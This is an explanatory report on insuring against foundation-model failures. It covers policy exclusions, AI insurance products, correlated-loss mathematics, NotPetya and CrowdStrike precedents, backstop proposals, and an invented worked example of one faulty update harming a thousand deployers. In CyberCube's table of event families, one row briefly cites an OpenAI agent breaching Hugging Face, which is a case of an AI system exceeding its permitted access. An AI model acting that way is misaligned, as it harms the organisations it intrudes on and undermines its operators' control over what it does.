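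Lyons explains that ISO's definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The definition therefore seems to include a language model that the app uses only to produce a single number.

The exclusion in CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and many US courts interpret that phrase broadly. If the model misread a dose and the app maker also failed to check it against a safe range, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even though the app maker's carelessness contributed to the injury.

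The ISO exclusions make little difference to coverage for most upstream failures. General liability insurance does not normally cover pure economic loss, so it would not have covered the shops' $2 million in mistaken discounts even without the exclusions.

In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a broader exclusion that could remove more of the cover deployers need. It is for directors' and officers' insurance, errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, and policies for people who manage benefit plans. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes claims over using or developing AI, content made with AI, and a policyholder's failure to identify AI content from others. Hinton reports that it also excludes claims over vendor relationships, which could include a claim that a deployer carelessly chose an unreliable provider. If a deployer's only product runs on a foundation model, a tech E&O policy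 with this exclusion would cover almost nothing the deployer sells.

General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the claim comes later, while Tech E&O policies usually cover claims made during the policy year. So if a model fails in November, the deployer renews its Tech E&O policy with an AI exclusion in January, and a customer first complains in February, the exclusion may apply to the November failure. The deployer can often avoid this by telling its insurer about the problem before the old policy ends. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* predicts that insurers will exclude some or all AI uses in the next round of renewals.

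Nobody has published how many policies include the new exclusions. RAND had no adoption figures for ISO's forms, and Joe Lam, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know either. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told the same publication that more insurers were asking regulators for permission to use the exclusions and that she expected rapid adoption. Insurers with permission can still leave an exclusion out of a particular policy.

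Lam defends the exclusions, arguing that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. McMullin notes that insurers also have a reason to keep exclusions narrow, since broad ones make a policy less attractive to customers who use AI throughout their business. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). For example, if a shopper slips on a wet floor and an AI tool wrote the cleaning schedule, an insurer might argue that the injury arose out of AI.

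### Insurance written for AI failures

Some insurers have chosen to sell AI cover. Hinton and Leung and colleagues describe several products:

| Insurer | Cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Deployers' and developers' own losses, and claims against them, over underperformance, invented answers, bias, privacy, intellectual property and harmful content |
| Armilla | Standalone policies, with an emphasis on invented answers and wider AI liability |
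| AIUC | Standalone AI policies |
| AXA XL | An addition for firms developing their own AI applications, covering poisoned training data, rights to use training data and breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| Coalition | An addition covering AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfers, including those that use deepfakes |

Munich Re's and Armilla's policies come closest to covering a bad model update. Coalition's added coverage would help if criminals used a deepfake to trick a deployer into sending them money, but probably not if a model quoted the wrong price.

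Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018. This kind of insurance can pay a deployer without requiring it to prove which answers were wrong or trace individual complaints to a model update. Suppose a policy pays $50,000 for each week in which a model scores below 95% on an agreed test. If an update reduces the score to 91% for three weeks, the insurer owes $150,000. The test must resemble the deployer's real work, though, because a model could get worse at medical units without failing a test of general customer service.

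Dedicated cover may be hard to get or keep. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that specialist insurers, particularly at Lloyd's, often decline to cover risks from language models because they find them too unpredictable to price. Some policies make cover depend on how well a business manages its AI, so a deployer with no record of its testing could lose its whole claim instead of paying a higher premium.

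Leung and colleagues mapped the market by comparing 55 AI threats, many taken from security catalogues current to May 2026, with 14 AI insurance products, six older kinds of policy, and six actual or expected exclusions. Three people independently rated each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded, or without a public position. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious rating if doubt remained.

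The ratings are based mostly on insurers' public statements, not on signed contracts. If a product page named "hallucination" as a covered risk, the researchers counted it as covered, even though the contract might contain exceptions. They therefore treat their count of covered risks as an upper bound. The 55 threats also overlap, because the security catalogues list several closely related attacks separately.

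Leung and colleagues conclude that insurers are dividing AI risk by type of failure. Munich Re emphasises performance, Coalition emphasises deepfakes, and Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC emphasise intellectual property and technology errors. This makes it harder to insure against an upstream failure, because a deployer cannot know in advance whether its provider will suffer an outage, a security flaw or a bad update. The deployer may need several policies, and each insurer may argue that another should pay.

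The researchers place more than one risk outside conventional insurance, but they consider only one of them genuinely new. Claims could accumulate because many policyholders depend on the same few foundation models.

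## Why one shared failure strains insurers

An insurer can promise $1 million of cover for about $10,000 a year because it expects few of its customers to claim at the same time. This approach, called pooling, works well for warehouse fires because a fire in one city doesn't make a fire in another more likely. But a faulty foundation model could harm thousands of policyholders in the same week, and their combined premiums might cover only a fraction of the claims.

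### How a shared cause defeats pooling

Suppose an insurer sells n policies, and each has a probability p of paying its full limit L in a given year. The expected total is n × p × L, whether or not the claims are related. But the total varies much more from year to year if policyholders tend to suffer losses together. The correlation r measures this tendency for each pair of policies. It is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. The variance of the total loss is

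n p(1 − p) L² × [1 + (n − 1) r]

The part before the bracket is the variance for unrelated losses. The bracket accounts for correlation, whose effect grows with the number of other policies that might claim alongside each one. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far a year's losses typically fall from the average.

For 10,000 policies of $1 million, each with a 1% chance of a claim, the results are:

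| Correlation r | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | About $10 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million | About $100 million |
| 1 | $100 million | About $995 million |

In the last row, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between policyholders' claims can mean catastrophic losses for an insurer. For example, a once-a-century failure that raised every policyholder's chance of a claim by ten percentage points would produce that correlation. The insurer would pay about $90 million in an ordinary year and $1.09 billion in the year of the failure.

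Selling more policies barely reduces an insurer's risk per policy when one failure can cause many claims. If losses are unrelated, growing from 10,000 policies to a million cuts the standard deviation from about $1,000 per policy to $100. With a correlation of 0.01 between losses, the standard deviation stays at about $10,000 per policy, as much as the expected claim.

The correlation also makes cover more expensive. EU rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. With unrelated losses, this insurer would need about $126 million, which is $26 million more than it expects to pay in claims. With the once-a-century failure, it would need about $990 million more than it expects to pay. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that additional money at risk, their return adds $9,900 to the cost of each policy instead of $260, which nearly doubles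 the price of cover.

Nobody knows how correlated losses from foundation model failures are. An insurer could try to reduce the correlation by selling to deployers that use different providers, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The insurer may also not know how much its customers depend on each model. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum point out in *AI Catastrophe Risk* that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for, so a company that drafts emails with Claude would look much the same as one that approves loans with it.

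Insurers normally pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. A reinsurer can combine the risk of Florida hurricanes with that of Japanese earthquakes because the two are unrelated. Combining risks works less well for AI. According to Insurance Business, the broker Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at once. CSIS compares the problem to terrorism or a pandemic.

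### How insurers map shared AI losses

RAND's September 2026 report names five ways in which AI losses could accumulate. According to Hinton, they include:

- **Universal attacks**, which exploit the same weakness in many AI systems
- **Common model dependency**, where a failure at one provider reaches all its customers
- **AI as a force multiplier**, which makes existing kinds of cyberattack faster or larger
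- **Legal shock**, where a court ruling or enforcement action exposes many companies to claims over a practice they share

Most upstream failures spread through common model dependency. Legal shock is harder for an insurer to limit because insuring customers that use different model providers doesn't help. If a court held that a common way of ranking job applicants with AI was discriminatory, thousands of employers could face claims, whichever model they used. Some claims might concern hiring decisions made years earlier.

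Laux and colleagues work for CyberCube, a company that sells risk models to insurers. They sort AI losses into six "event families":

| Family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulation and protected information | The way a company builds or uses AI breaks the law | Authors' copyright suit against Anthropic |
| Output generation | AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte's partial refund to Australia's government for a report with invented citations |
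| Automated decisions | AI makes a bad decision itself | An OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face |
| Physical perils | A bad decision causes physical harm | A $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use or manipulate AI | An attacker's AI-assisted break-ins to more than 600 security appliances |
| Supply chain and dependency | The technology behind an AI product fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 |

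Only the last two examples involve one event that hit many organisations. The sixth family covers outages, withdrawn models and models that someone has corrupted. It also covers failures in chips and cloud services, so two competing providers could fail at the same time if they rented computers from the same data centre.

A bad model update could belong to several of the six families. The fault begins in the technology supply chain, but one deployer might face claims over bad information and another over automated decisions. An insurer that counted only its cyber policies could miss larger losses under its tech E&O policies. Laux and colleagues therefore give insurers a grid of the six families against eleven kinds of policy, and ask them to mark each combination as covered, excluded or unclear. The grid helps insurers find their exposure, but they still have to estimate how likely each event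 is and how much it would cost.

### NotPetya and the Merck dispute

Software has already caused large shared losses. In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used. The program spread through company networks to multinationals such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

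The NotPetya cyberattack caused more than $10 billion in total damage, according to a White House assessment cited in a 2018 *Wired* article by Andy Greenberg. Property Claim Services, which estimates losses for the insurance industry, estimated that more than $3 billion of this was insured, about 90% of it under policies that did not expressly cover cyberattacks. Insurers may now be building up a similar exposure through "silent AI" cover, in policies that do not expressly address AI.

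Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion after NotPetya damaged around 40,000 of its computers. The company had "all risks" property insurance with a total limit of $1.75 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved and did not cover an attack that spread through commercial accounting software. About $700 million was still in dispute at that point. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, and did not disclose the terms.

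The insurers had counted on the war exclusion to keep the cost of a war out of ordinary property policies. Lloyd's responded to the wider problem by requiring new standalone cyber policies, from March 2023, to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. If a foreign government corrupted a widely used model, insurers and deployers could similarly dispute who was responsible and whether the damage was serious enough to trigger the exclusion. No war exclusion would apply to a provider's own careless update.

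### Insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a closer parallel to a bad model update, because it involved no attacker. Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The estimate includes only the largest US companies, so the worldwide loss was higher.

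| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | More than $10 billion (White House) | $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 excluding Microsoft (Parametrix) |
| Insured loss | More than $3 billion (Property Claim Services) | $0.54 to $1.08 billion for the same companies (Parametrix); $0.4 to $1.5 billion worldwide (CyberCube); $0.3 to $1 billion worldwide (Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker) |

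Neither software event threatened the insurance industry as a whole. The highest CrowdStrike figure was about a tenth of the roughly $15 billion that Munich Re estimates businesses worldwide paid for cyber insurance in 2024. A single large hurricane can cost insurers more than $50 billion. The CrowdStrike figures are early estimates from models, not totals of paid claims.

Insurers paid so little after the CrowdStrike outage partly because of waiting periods, retentions and low limits. Many businesses restored their computers before the waiting period ended. The same terms would protect insurers from a short model outage. If an outage cost each deployer $40,000 and every policy had a $50,000 retention, insurers would pay nothing, however many deployers were affected.

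Wrong answers could cost insurers more than crashes. Tech E&O policies have retentions but usually no waiting period, and a faulty model can keep producing errors for weeks before anyone notices, while a crashed computer is obvious at once.

### The provider's own insurance

Insurers are also reluctant to sell model providers enough liability cover. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic wrote that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity*). It also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits,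 so these warnings don't show that such an incident is likely.

Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over its use of pirated books, and has reportedly had to use its own money to do so. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, while Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), summarising a Financial Times report, attributes only some of it to the company's own funds. The exact share is unclear, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

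OpenAI had secured as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Semafor. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. In the earlier German example, a model that misread doses caused €200 million of injuries. A similar case could use up most of a $300 million policy before the provider faced claims in other countries.

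The same article quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said insurers could not afford a provider's mistake that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A cap on the provider's liability reduces that danger for its insurer and can make the provider easier to insure. But the cap leaves more of the loss with deployers, their customers and their insurers, which can make deployers harder to insure.

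### Paying from the provider's own funds

A company self-insures when it plans to pay losses from its own money. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' funds to settle lawsuits. By then OpenAI had raised $60 billion and Anthropic $32 billion, so either could have afforded a $1.5 billion settlement. But providers raise most of this money to buy computing power and train models. Unless a provider keeps a separate reserve, it may have spent the money by the time an injured person wins a case.

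Some large companies put such a reserve in a captive, an insurance company they own. This makes the money easier to protect and can give them access to reinsurance. But a captive that insures only its owner and has no reinsurance does not share the risk with anyone else, so the owner still bears the whole loss.

Providers could instead share a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, a co-founder of the AI insurer AIUC, proposes one for the leading AI companies, which would put their own money at stake. But a mutual needs many members to pool risk well. Suppose five providers each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 billion loss. Their expected losses total $50 million a year, so one loss would consume 20 years of premiums set at that level. If the providers' models shared a flaw, several members might make claims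 at once.

### Limiting or spreading a shared loss

Insurers that want to keep selling cover can limit what they pay for one event. In 2021, Chubb introduced separate terms for "widespread" cyber events, which can have lower limits than an attack on a single company.

In the earlier example, the once-a-century failure caused about 1,000 extra claims of $1 million each. If each policy paid only $100,000 for a widespread event, the insurer's total for the year would fall from $1.09 billion to about $190 million, but each affected deployer would cover the remaining $900,000 itself.

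The policy would also have to define what counts as one event. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs degraded Claude's answers. A deployer with a limit of $100,000 per event might argue that these were three events and claim $300,000, while its insurer would call them one.

*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) recommends a combined limit for all of a customer's AI claims. Without one, a deployer with $1 million policies for cyber, tech E&O and general liability might claim up to $3 million after a single faulty update. A combined limit of $1 million would prevent that. While insurers have little data on losses, the paper also recommends quota-share reinsurance, in which a reinsurer takes a fixed share of both premiums and claims. If the reinsurer took a 40% share, an insurer facing $1.09 billion in claims would be left with $654 million. A reinsurer that made the same deal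 with ten insurers would take on much of the accumulated risk itself.

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put money into a trust and earn interest. If a specified disaster happens, the trust uses their money to pay the insurer, and otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends. In late 2023 Axis, Beazley, Swiss Re and Chubb raised a total of $415 million through bonds covering large cyber losses. A bond for AI might pay if a named provider's service stayed offline for more than 24 hours. That condition would be simple to check, but the bond would pay nothing after a bad update that left the service running.

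Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. A major AI failure, however, might cut the share prices of AI companies and of businesses that depend on them. Investors who held those shares along with bonds covering AI failures could then lose money on both at the same time. They would probably demand a higher return on the bonds for that risk.

Many insurers are avoiding the risk of a shared failure by excluding AI losses. Those that cover AI losses usually cap cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

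### A federal backstop modelled on nuclear liability

CSIS proposes that the US government help cover catastrophic AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. It wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents, and introduce it in stages.

Under the nuclear law, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute afterwards, up to about $158 million for each reactor plus a 5% surcharge. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses.

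The nuclear industry's system of sharing accident costs among operators would be difficult to copy for AI because so few companies are leading providers. If six of them had to raise $15 billion after an accident, each would owe $2.5 billion. An accident at one reactor doesn't usually damage the others, but several models may share the flaw that caused an AI failure. The providers expected to contribute could then be facing lawsuits of their own.

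The nuclear law also pays people who have a legal claim for an accident. It would do little for a shop that lost sales to a faulty chatbot, since the shop often has no claim against the provider. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which CSIS also cites as a model, might suit such losses better. It requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and reimburses them for 80% of their losses above a large deductible, up to an industry-wide limit. A similar law for AI could support deployers' own policies, including cover for lost income.

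Either version could subsidise risk. Suppose a provider can spend $30 million on a precaution that reduces the chance of a $20 billion catastrophe by half a percentage point. The precaution is worthwhile because it saves an expected $100 million. But if the law caps the provider's liability at $5 billion and the government pays the rest, the provider's expected saving is only $25 million, so it has a financial reason to skip the precaution. Economists call this moral hazard, and LawAI notes that critics raise the same objection to private insurance for AI firms.

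Supporters of a backstop can answer that a provider with $5 billion in assets can't pay a $20 billion judgment anyway. Without a backstop, it would have much the same incentive to prevent failures, and much of what victims are owed would go unpaid. This answer is weaker for Google, which could pay far more than $5 billion. A government could restore some of the incentive by charging riskier providers more for the guarantee, but it would have to estimate the risks that insurers say they cannot price.

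The nuclear subsidy appears to be small. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued it at about $600,000 a year per reactor, though some economists' estimates are higher. But nuclear operators also need a federal licence and undergo regular inspections, which limit how much risk they can impose on others. CSIS proposes licensing independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety practices. Without such checks, a federal guarantee would protect careless AI providers as well as careful ones.

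The government could estimate the possible losses before promising to cover any of them. It already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If several insurers had to calculate what they would owe after the same faulty update, the results could show how much of the loss private insurance could bear.

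## A worked example of one faulty update and a thousand businesses

The following case and its figures are invented. The case traces the loss from a single faulty update through the contracts, lawsuits and insurance policies to show how much each party bears.

A provider updates its model, which a thousand deployers use to set prices in the ordering services they run for shops. The update causes the model to misprice orders for three days. Each deployer pays the provider $100,000 a year. Each loses $1.2 million, mostly in lost profit, and owes its customers another $0.8 million for orders the shops had to honour at the wrong price. The losses total $2 million per deployer and $2 billion in all.

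The base case assumes that:

- The provider broke a promise in its contract and pays each deployer the full liability cap of one year's fees.
- 400 deployers have dependent business interruption cover, which pays each of them $0.5 million.
- 500 deployers have tech E&O policies, which pay each of them $0.7 million towards what it owes its customers.
- Deployers keep what they recover from the provider and pass none of it to their insurers.
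- Every deployer survives and pays its customers in full.

| Step | Calculation | Payment | Loss left with deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update misprices orders | 1,000 × ($1.2 million + $0.8 million) | None yet | $2 billion |
| The provider pays up to its cap | 1,000 × $0.1 million | $100 million | $1.9 billion |
| Business interruption insurers pay | 400 × $0.5 million | $200 million | $1.7 billion |
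| Liability insurers pay | 500 × $0.7 million | $350 million | $1.35 billion |

Deployers bear $1.35 billion of the loss (67.5%), their insurers pay $550 million (27.5%) and the provider pays $100 million (5%). The figures exclude legal costs, and the provider's share includes anything its own insurer pays.

The average hides large differences between deployers. If owning one kind of policy makes a deployer no more likely to own the other, the loss falls like this:

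| Insurance | Deployers | Loss each one keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 200 | $0.7 million |
| Tech E&O only | 300 | $1.2 million |
| Business interruption only | 200 | $1.4 million |
| Neither | 300 | $1.9 million |

### How the insurers reach their figures

Suppose a deployer's own $1.2 million loss builds up evenly over the 72 hours, at about $16,667 an hour. Its business interruption policy has a 12-hour waiting period, a $250,000 retention and a $500,000 sublimit. Before the sublimit, the insurer would owe:

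$16,667 × (72 − 12) − $250,000 ≈ $750,000

The sublimit cuts this to $500,000. According to Zywave, an insurance data company, waiting periods typically range from eight to 24 hours. Any period in that range would produce the same payment here, because the sublimit caps it. Zywave also reports that insurers often sold this cover with full limits instead of a sublimit. If all 400 deployers had bought it that way, they would have collected $300 million instead of $200 million.

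These payments depend on insurers treating three days of wrong prices as an interruption. A sample clause from IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, covers loss from the "partial or complete interruption of computer systems", but a model that quotes wrong prices is still running. If each deployer took a day to notice the error and then switched off its ordering service for two days, an insurer might count only those two days. That would reduce each payment to $350,000 and the total to $140 million.

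The liability payment is $0.8 million less a $100,000 retention, assuming the insurer applies the retention only once. Lyons describes a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims. A pricing error could also produce thousands of identical claims. If a deployer owed 4,000 shops $200 each and its policy applied the retention to every claim separately, the insurer would pay nothing. Policies often avoid this by treating related claims as one.

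The assumption that deployers keep the provider's $100 million matters less. If insurers took the share of every deployer they had paid, between $50 million and $90 million would move from deployers to insurers, depending on how many deployers had both policies. The default rule in many states compensates the customer before the insurer. That would favour the deployers here, because even one with both policies has $0.8 million of uninsured loss before the provider pays.

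### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption in the base case. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with shares of the $2 billion in brackets.

| Change | Provider | Insurers | Deployers | End customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 100 (5%) | 550 (27.5%) | 1,350 (67.5%) | 0 |
| The exclusion of consequential loss defeats the contract claim | 0 | 550 (27.5%) | 1,450 (72.5%) | 0 |
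| Gross negligence removes the cap | 2,000 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All liability policies exclude AI | 100 (5%) | 200 (10%) | 1,700 (85%) | 0 |
| Business interruption insurers refuse to pay | 100 (5%) | 350 (17.5%) | 1,550 (77.5%) | 0 |
| Deployers' own contracts bar their customers' claims | 100 (5%) | 200 (10%) | 900 (45%) | 800 (40%) |
| 100 deployers without liability cover fail | 100 (5%) | 550 (27.5%) | 1,270 (63.5%) | 80 (4%) |
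| The fault injures people | 500 (25%) | 350 (17.5%) | 1,150 (57.5%) | 0 |

The consequential loss row is more realistic than the base case for a small deployer on standard terms, which exclude lost profit and promise little about the model's answers. The deployer might recover the fees it paid for three days of useless prices. At fees of $100,000 a year, that is about $820 per deployer, or less than $1 million for all 1,000.

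**Gross negligence** has by far the largest effect of these changes. If it removes both the cap and the exclusion of consequential loss, the provider owes the whole $2 billion. Deployers would then collect $2.55 billion from the provider and their insurers for a $2 billion loss. They can't keep the excess, so the table assumes that insurers get their $550 million back through subrogation. It also assumes that every deployer proves its full loss, which is optimistic, since the provider would argue that many of them should have noticed the wrong prices sooner.

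Gross negligence is hard to prove, but even a small chance of it matters. If the deployers have a one-in-ten chance of removing the cap for everyone, and otherwise recover the capped amount, the provider's expected payment is:

0.1 × $2 billion + 0.9 × $100 million = $290 million

That is nearly three times the payment in the base case.

A cap might also fail if the model acts as an agent and places the orders itself. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Like the other warnings in the prospectus, this is not a prediction.

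A leading provider could probably afford the $2 billion. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts the company's liquidity at about $146.6 billion on 30 September 2026, including $14.8 billion it could borrow. The company also had $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due over the following 12 months. A smaller provider might fail, and the deployers would then recover only part of what it owed them.

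**AI exclusions.** If every liability policy excluded AI, deployers would pay another $350 million. Every 100 deployers that lose cover add $70 million, or 3.5 percentage points, to the deployers' share. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns that exclusions are spreading through E&O policies as well as general liability policies. But some insurers will probably not adopt them. Some British insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

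**Deployers' own contracts.** In the base case, the shops can claim their full $800 million. If the deployers had copied their provider's terms in their own contracts, the shops might claim almost nothing. That would save the liability insurers $350 million and the deployers $450 million, but the provider's bill would stay the same.

**Insolvency.** If customers recover nothing in the bankruptcies, the 100 failed deployers leave them with $80 million of losses. The table still assigns the failed deployers' own losses to them, although lenders and other creditors would bear some of those losses. The change is small only because the example assumes 100 failures. If all 500 deployers without liability cover failed, their customers would lose $400 million.

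AI exclusions would make such failures more likely. In this row, one in five deployers without liability cover fails. If every policy excluded AI and the same proportion held, 200 deployers would fail and leave their customers to bear $160 million in losses.

**Injuries.** A pricing error is unlikely to hurt anyone, so in this row the 1,000 deployers run medication apps and the update misreads doses. Each deployer still loses $1.2 million of its own, because its app shuts down for three days. The $0.8 million it owed its customers becomes compensation for injured patients. The provider's cap doesn't bind the patients, and the provider is assumed to bear half the fault and the deployers the other half.

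The provider then pays $400 million towards the injuries on top of the $100 million it owes under its contracts. The deployers owe the other half, or $400,000 each. General liability policies cover 500 of them above a $100,000 retention each, paying $150 million in total. These shares would change if the provider could enforce an indemnity that makes deployers repay it. Every ten percentage points of fault that a court moves from the deployers to the provider adds $80 million to the provider's bill. The provider would pay $340 million in total if it bore 30% of the fault, and $900 million if it bore all of it.

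Insurers' new standard exclusions for generative AI apply to general liability policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use these forms or their own equivalents by April 2026. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. Despite the article's title, a count of filings doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion. If all 500 policies in this example contained one, the deployers would have to pay the $150 million themselves.

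### Which figures have evidence behind them

The fee is realistic for a large customer. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million, so the deployers in the example are near the bottom of that group. The group is also growing fast, up from the 6,000 that the Financial Times reported in August, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

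When a customer's spending grows fast, a cap based on past fees lags behind it. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If a deployer's spending grew steadily at that pace, its fees over the past 12 months would be about 40% of its current annual rate. A deployer now spending $100,000 a year would have a cap of about $40,000. If all 1,000 deployers were in that position, the provider would pay $40 million, or 2% of the loss.

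The size of the loss is much less certain. With liability capped at one year's fees, the provider's share depends on the ratio of loss to annual fees. In the example the ratio is 20 to 1, so the provider pays 5% of the loss. At 5 to 1 it would pay 20%, and at 100 to 1 it would pay 1%. Delta's claimed loss was more than 100 times what it apparently paid CrowdStrike for the subscription term, but one airline's dispute is weak evidence about a thousand software companies.

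Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated an average loss of $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* notes that healthcare companies bore $1.94 billion of the total, more than any other sector. These companies are far larger than most deployers, and their computers crashed instead of giving wrong answers, but the estimates show that one fault can cost some businesses many times more than others. Unequal losses would probably reduce the insurers' share in the example, because sublimits would cap payments to the deployers that lost the most.

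The business interruption payments cover about 17% of the deployers' own $1.2 billion loss, which is within the 10% to 20% that Parametrix expected insurance to cover for the Fortune 500 after the CrowdStrike outage.

In other ways the example is generous to deployers. The three-day fault outlasts the usual waiting periods. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks those periods left many American companies without a valid claim after the CrowdStrike outage. RT Specialty's *Dependent BI*, a broker's paper, explains that in 2024 most standalone cyber policies covered a supplier's failure only if it was a security failure. Some insurers have since added cover for software defects, but not all have, so it is doubtful that 400 deployers in 1,000 would have a policy that pays for a faulty update.

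Much less evidence supports the assumptions that most affect how much each party pays. No loss data support the assumed 500 liability policies, the 100 bankruptcies or the provider's assumed half of the fault for injuries. The chance of proving gross negligence matters most, but courts have decided too few comparable software cases for anyone to estimate it. A final ruling for Delta would show that a supplier can lose its liability cap over an untested update, but not how often deployers would win.

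## In theory, when liability makes releases safer

A provider that pays for only part of the damage from a bad release has less reason to prevent one. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the standard economic model, in which a company decides how much to spend on care by comparing the expense with the damages it expects to pay. Care means anything that makes an accident less likely, which for a model provider includes testing an update, releasing it in stages and preparing to reverse it.

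### The care model

Let x be the provider's level of care, c(x) the cost of that care and p(x) the chance that a release fails. L is the total loss from a failure, s is the share of it that the provider pays, and R is the future profit the provider loses because customers leave. The provider chooses x to minimise

c(x) + p(x) × (sL + R)

The cost to society is

c(x) + p(x) × L

The second formula omits R because the business one provider loses mostly goes to its competitors. More care is worthwhile as long as an extra dollar of it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. The provider therefore stops too early if it has less at stake than society does, which happens when

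R < (1 − s)L

If R is larger than that, the provider is too cautious. It might hold back a useful model for months because it fears bad publicity more than the harm justifies.

### A $10 million staged rollout

Suppose a provider can release an update to a few deployers first, at a cost of $10 million in engineering and delay. This staged rollout cuts the chance of a $2 billion failure from 2% to 1%, which averts $20 million of expected loss, twice its cost. But a provider that bears 5% of the loss, as in the worked example, saves only $1 million in expected damages.

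Fear of losing customers can provide the rest of the incentive. The rollout pays for itself once the provider has $1 billion at stake. Liability accounts for $100 million of that, so about $900 million of future profit must also be at stake.

| Provider's share of the loss | Expected damages the rollout saves | Future profit that must be at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | $1 billion |
| 5% | $1 million | $900 million |
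| 25% | $5 million | $500 million |
| 50% | $10 million | None |

The thousand deployers in the worked example together pay the provider $100 million a year. Losing all of them for nine years would cost the provider less than $900 million in profit, since serving them also costs money. A large provider could more easily lose $900 million if the failure also scared off other customers. Anthropic's larger customers paid it $26.1 billion in the year to September 2026. If half of that were profit, losing 7% of that business for one year would cost Anthropic about $900 million.

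Even then, the provider would have only half as much at stake as society. It would reject a second precaution that cost $15 million and reduced expected losses by another $20 million, because it would save only $10 million itself.

A liability cap that fails after gross negligence gives the provider a stronger reason to take basic precautions. If skipping the rollout creates the one-in-ten chance of losing the cap from the worked example, the provider's expected bill for a failure rises from $100 million to $290 million. If the rollout removes that risk, it saves

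2% × $290 million − 1% × $100 million = $4.8 million

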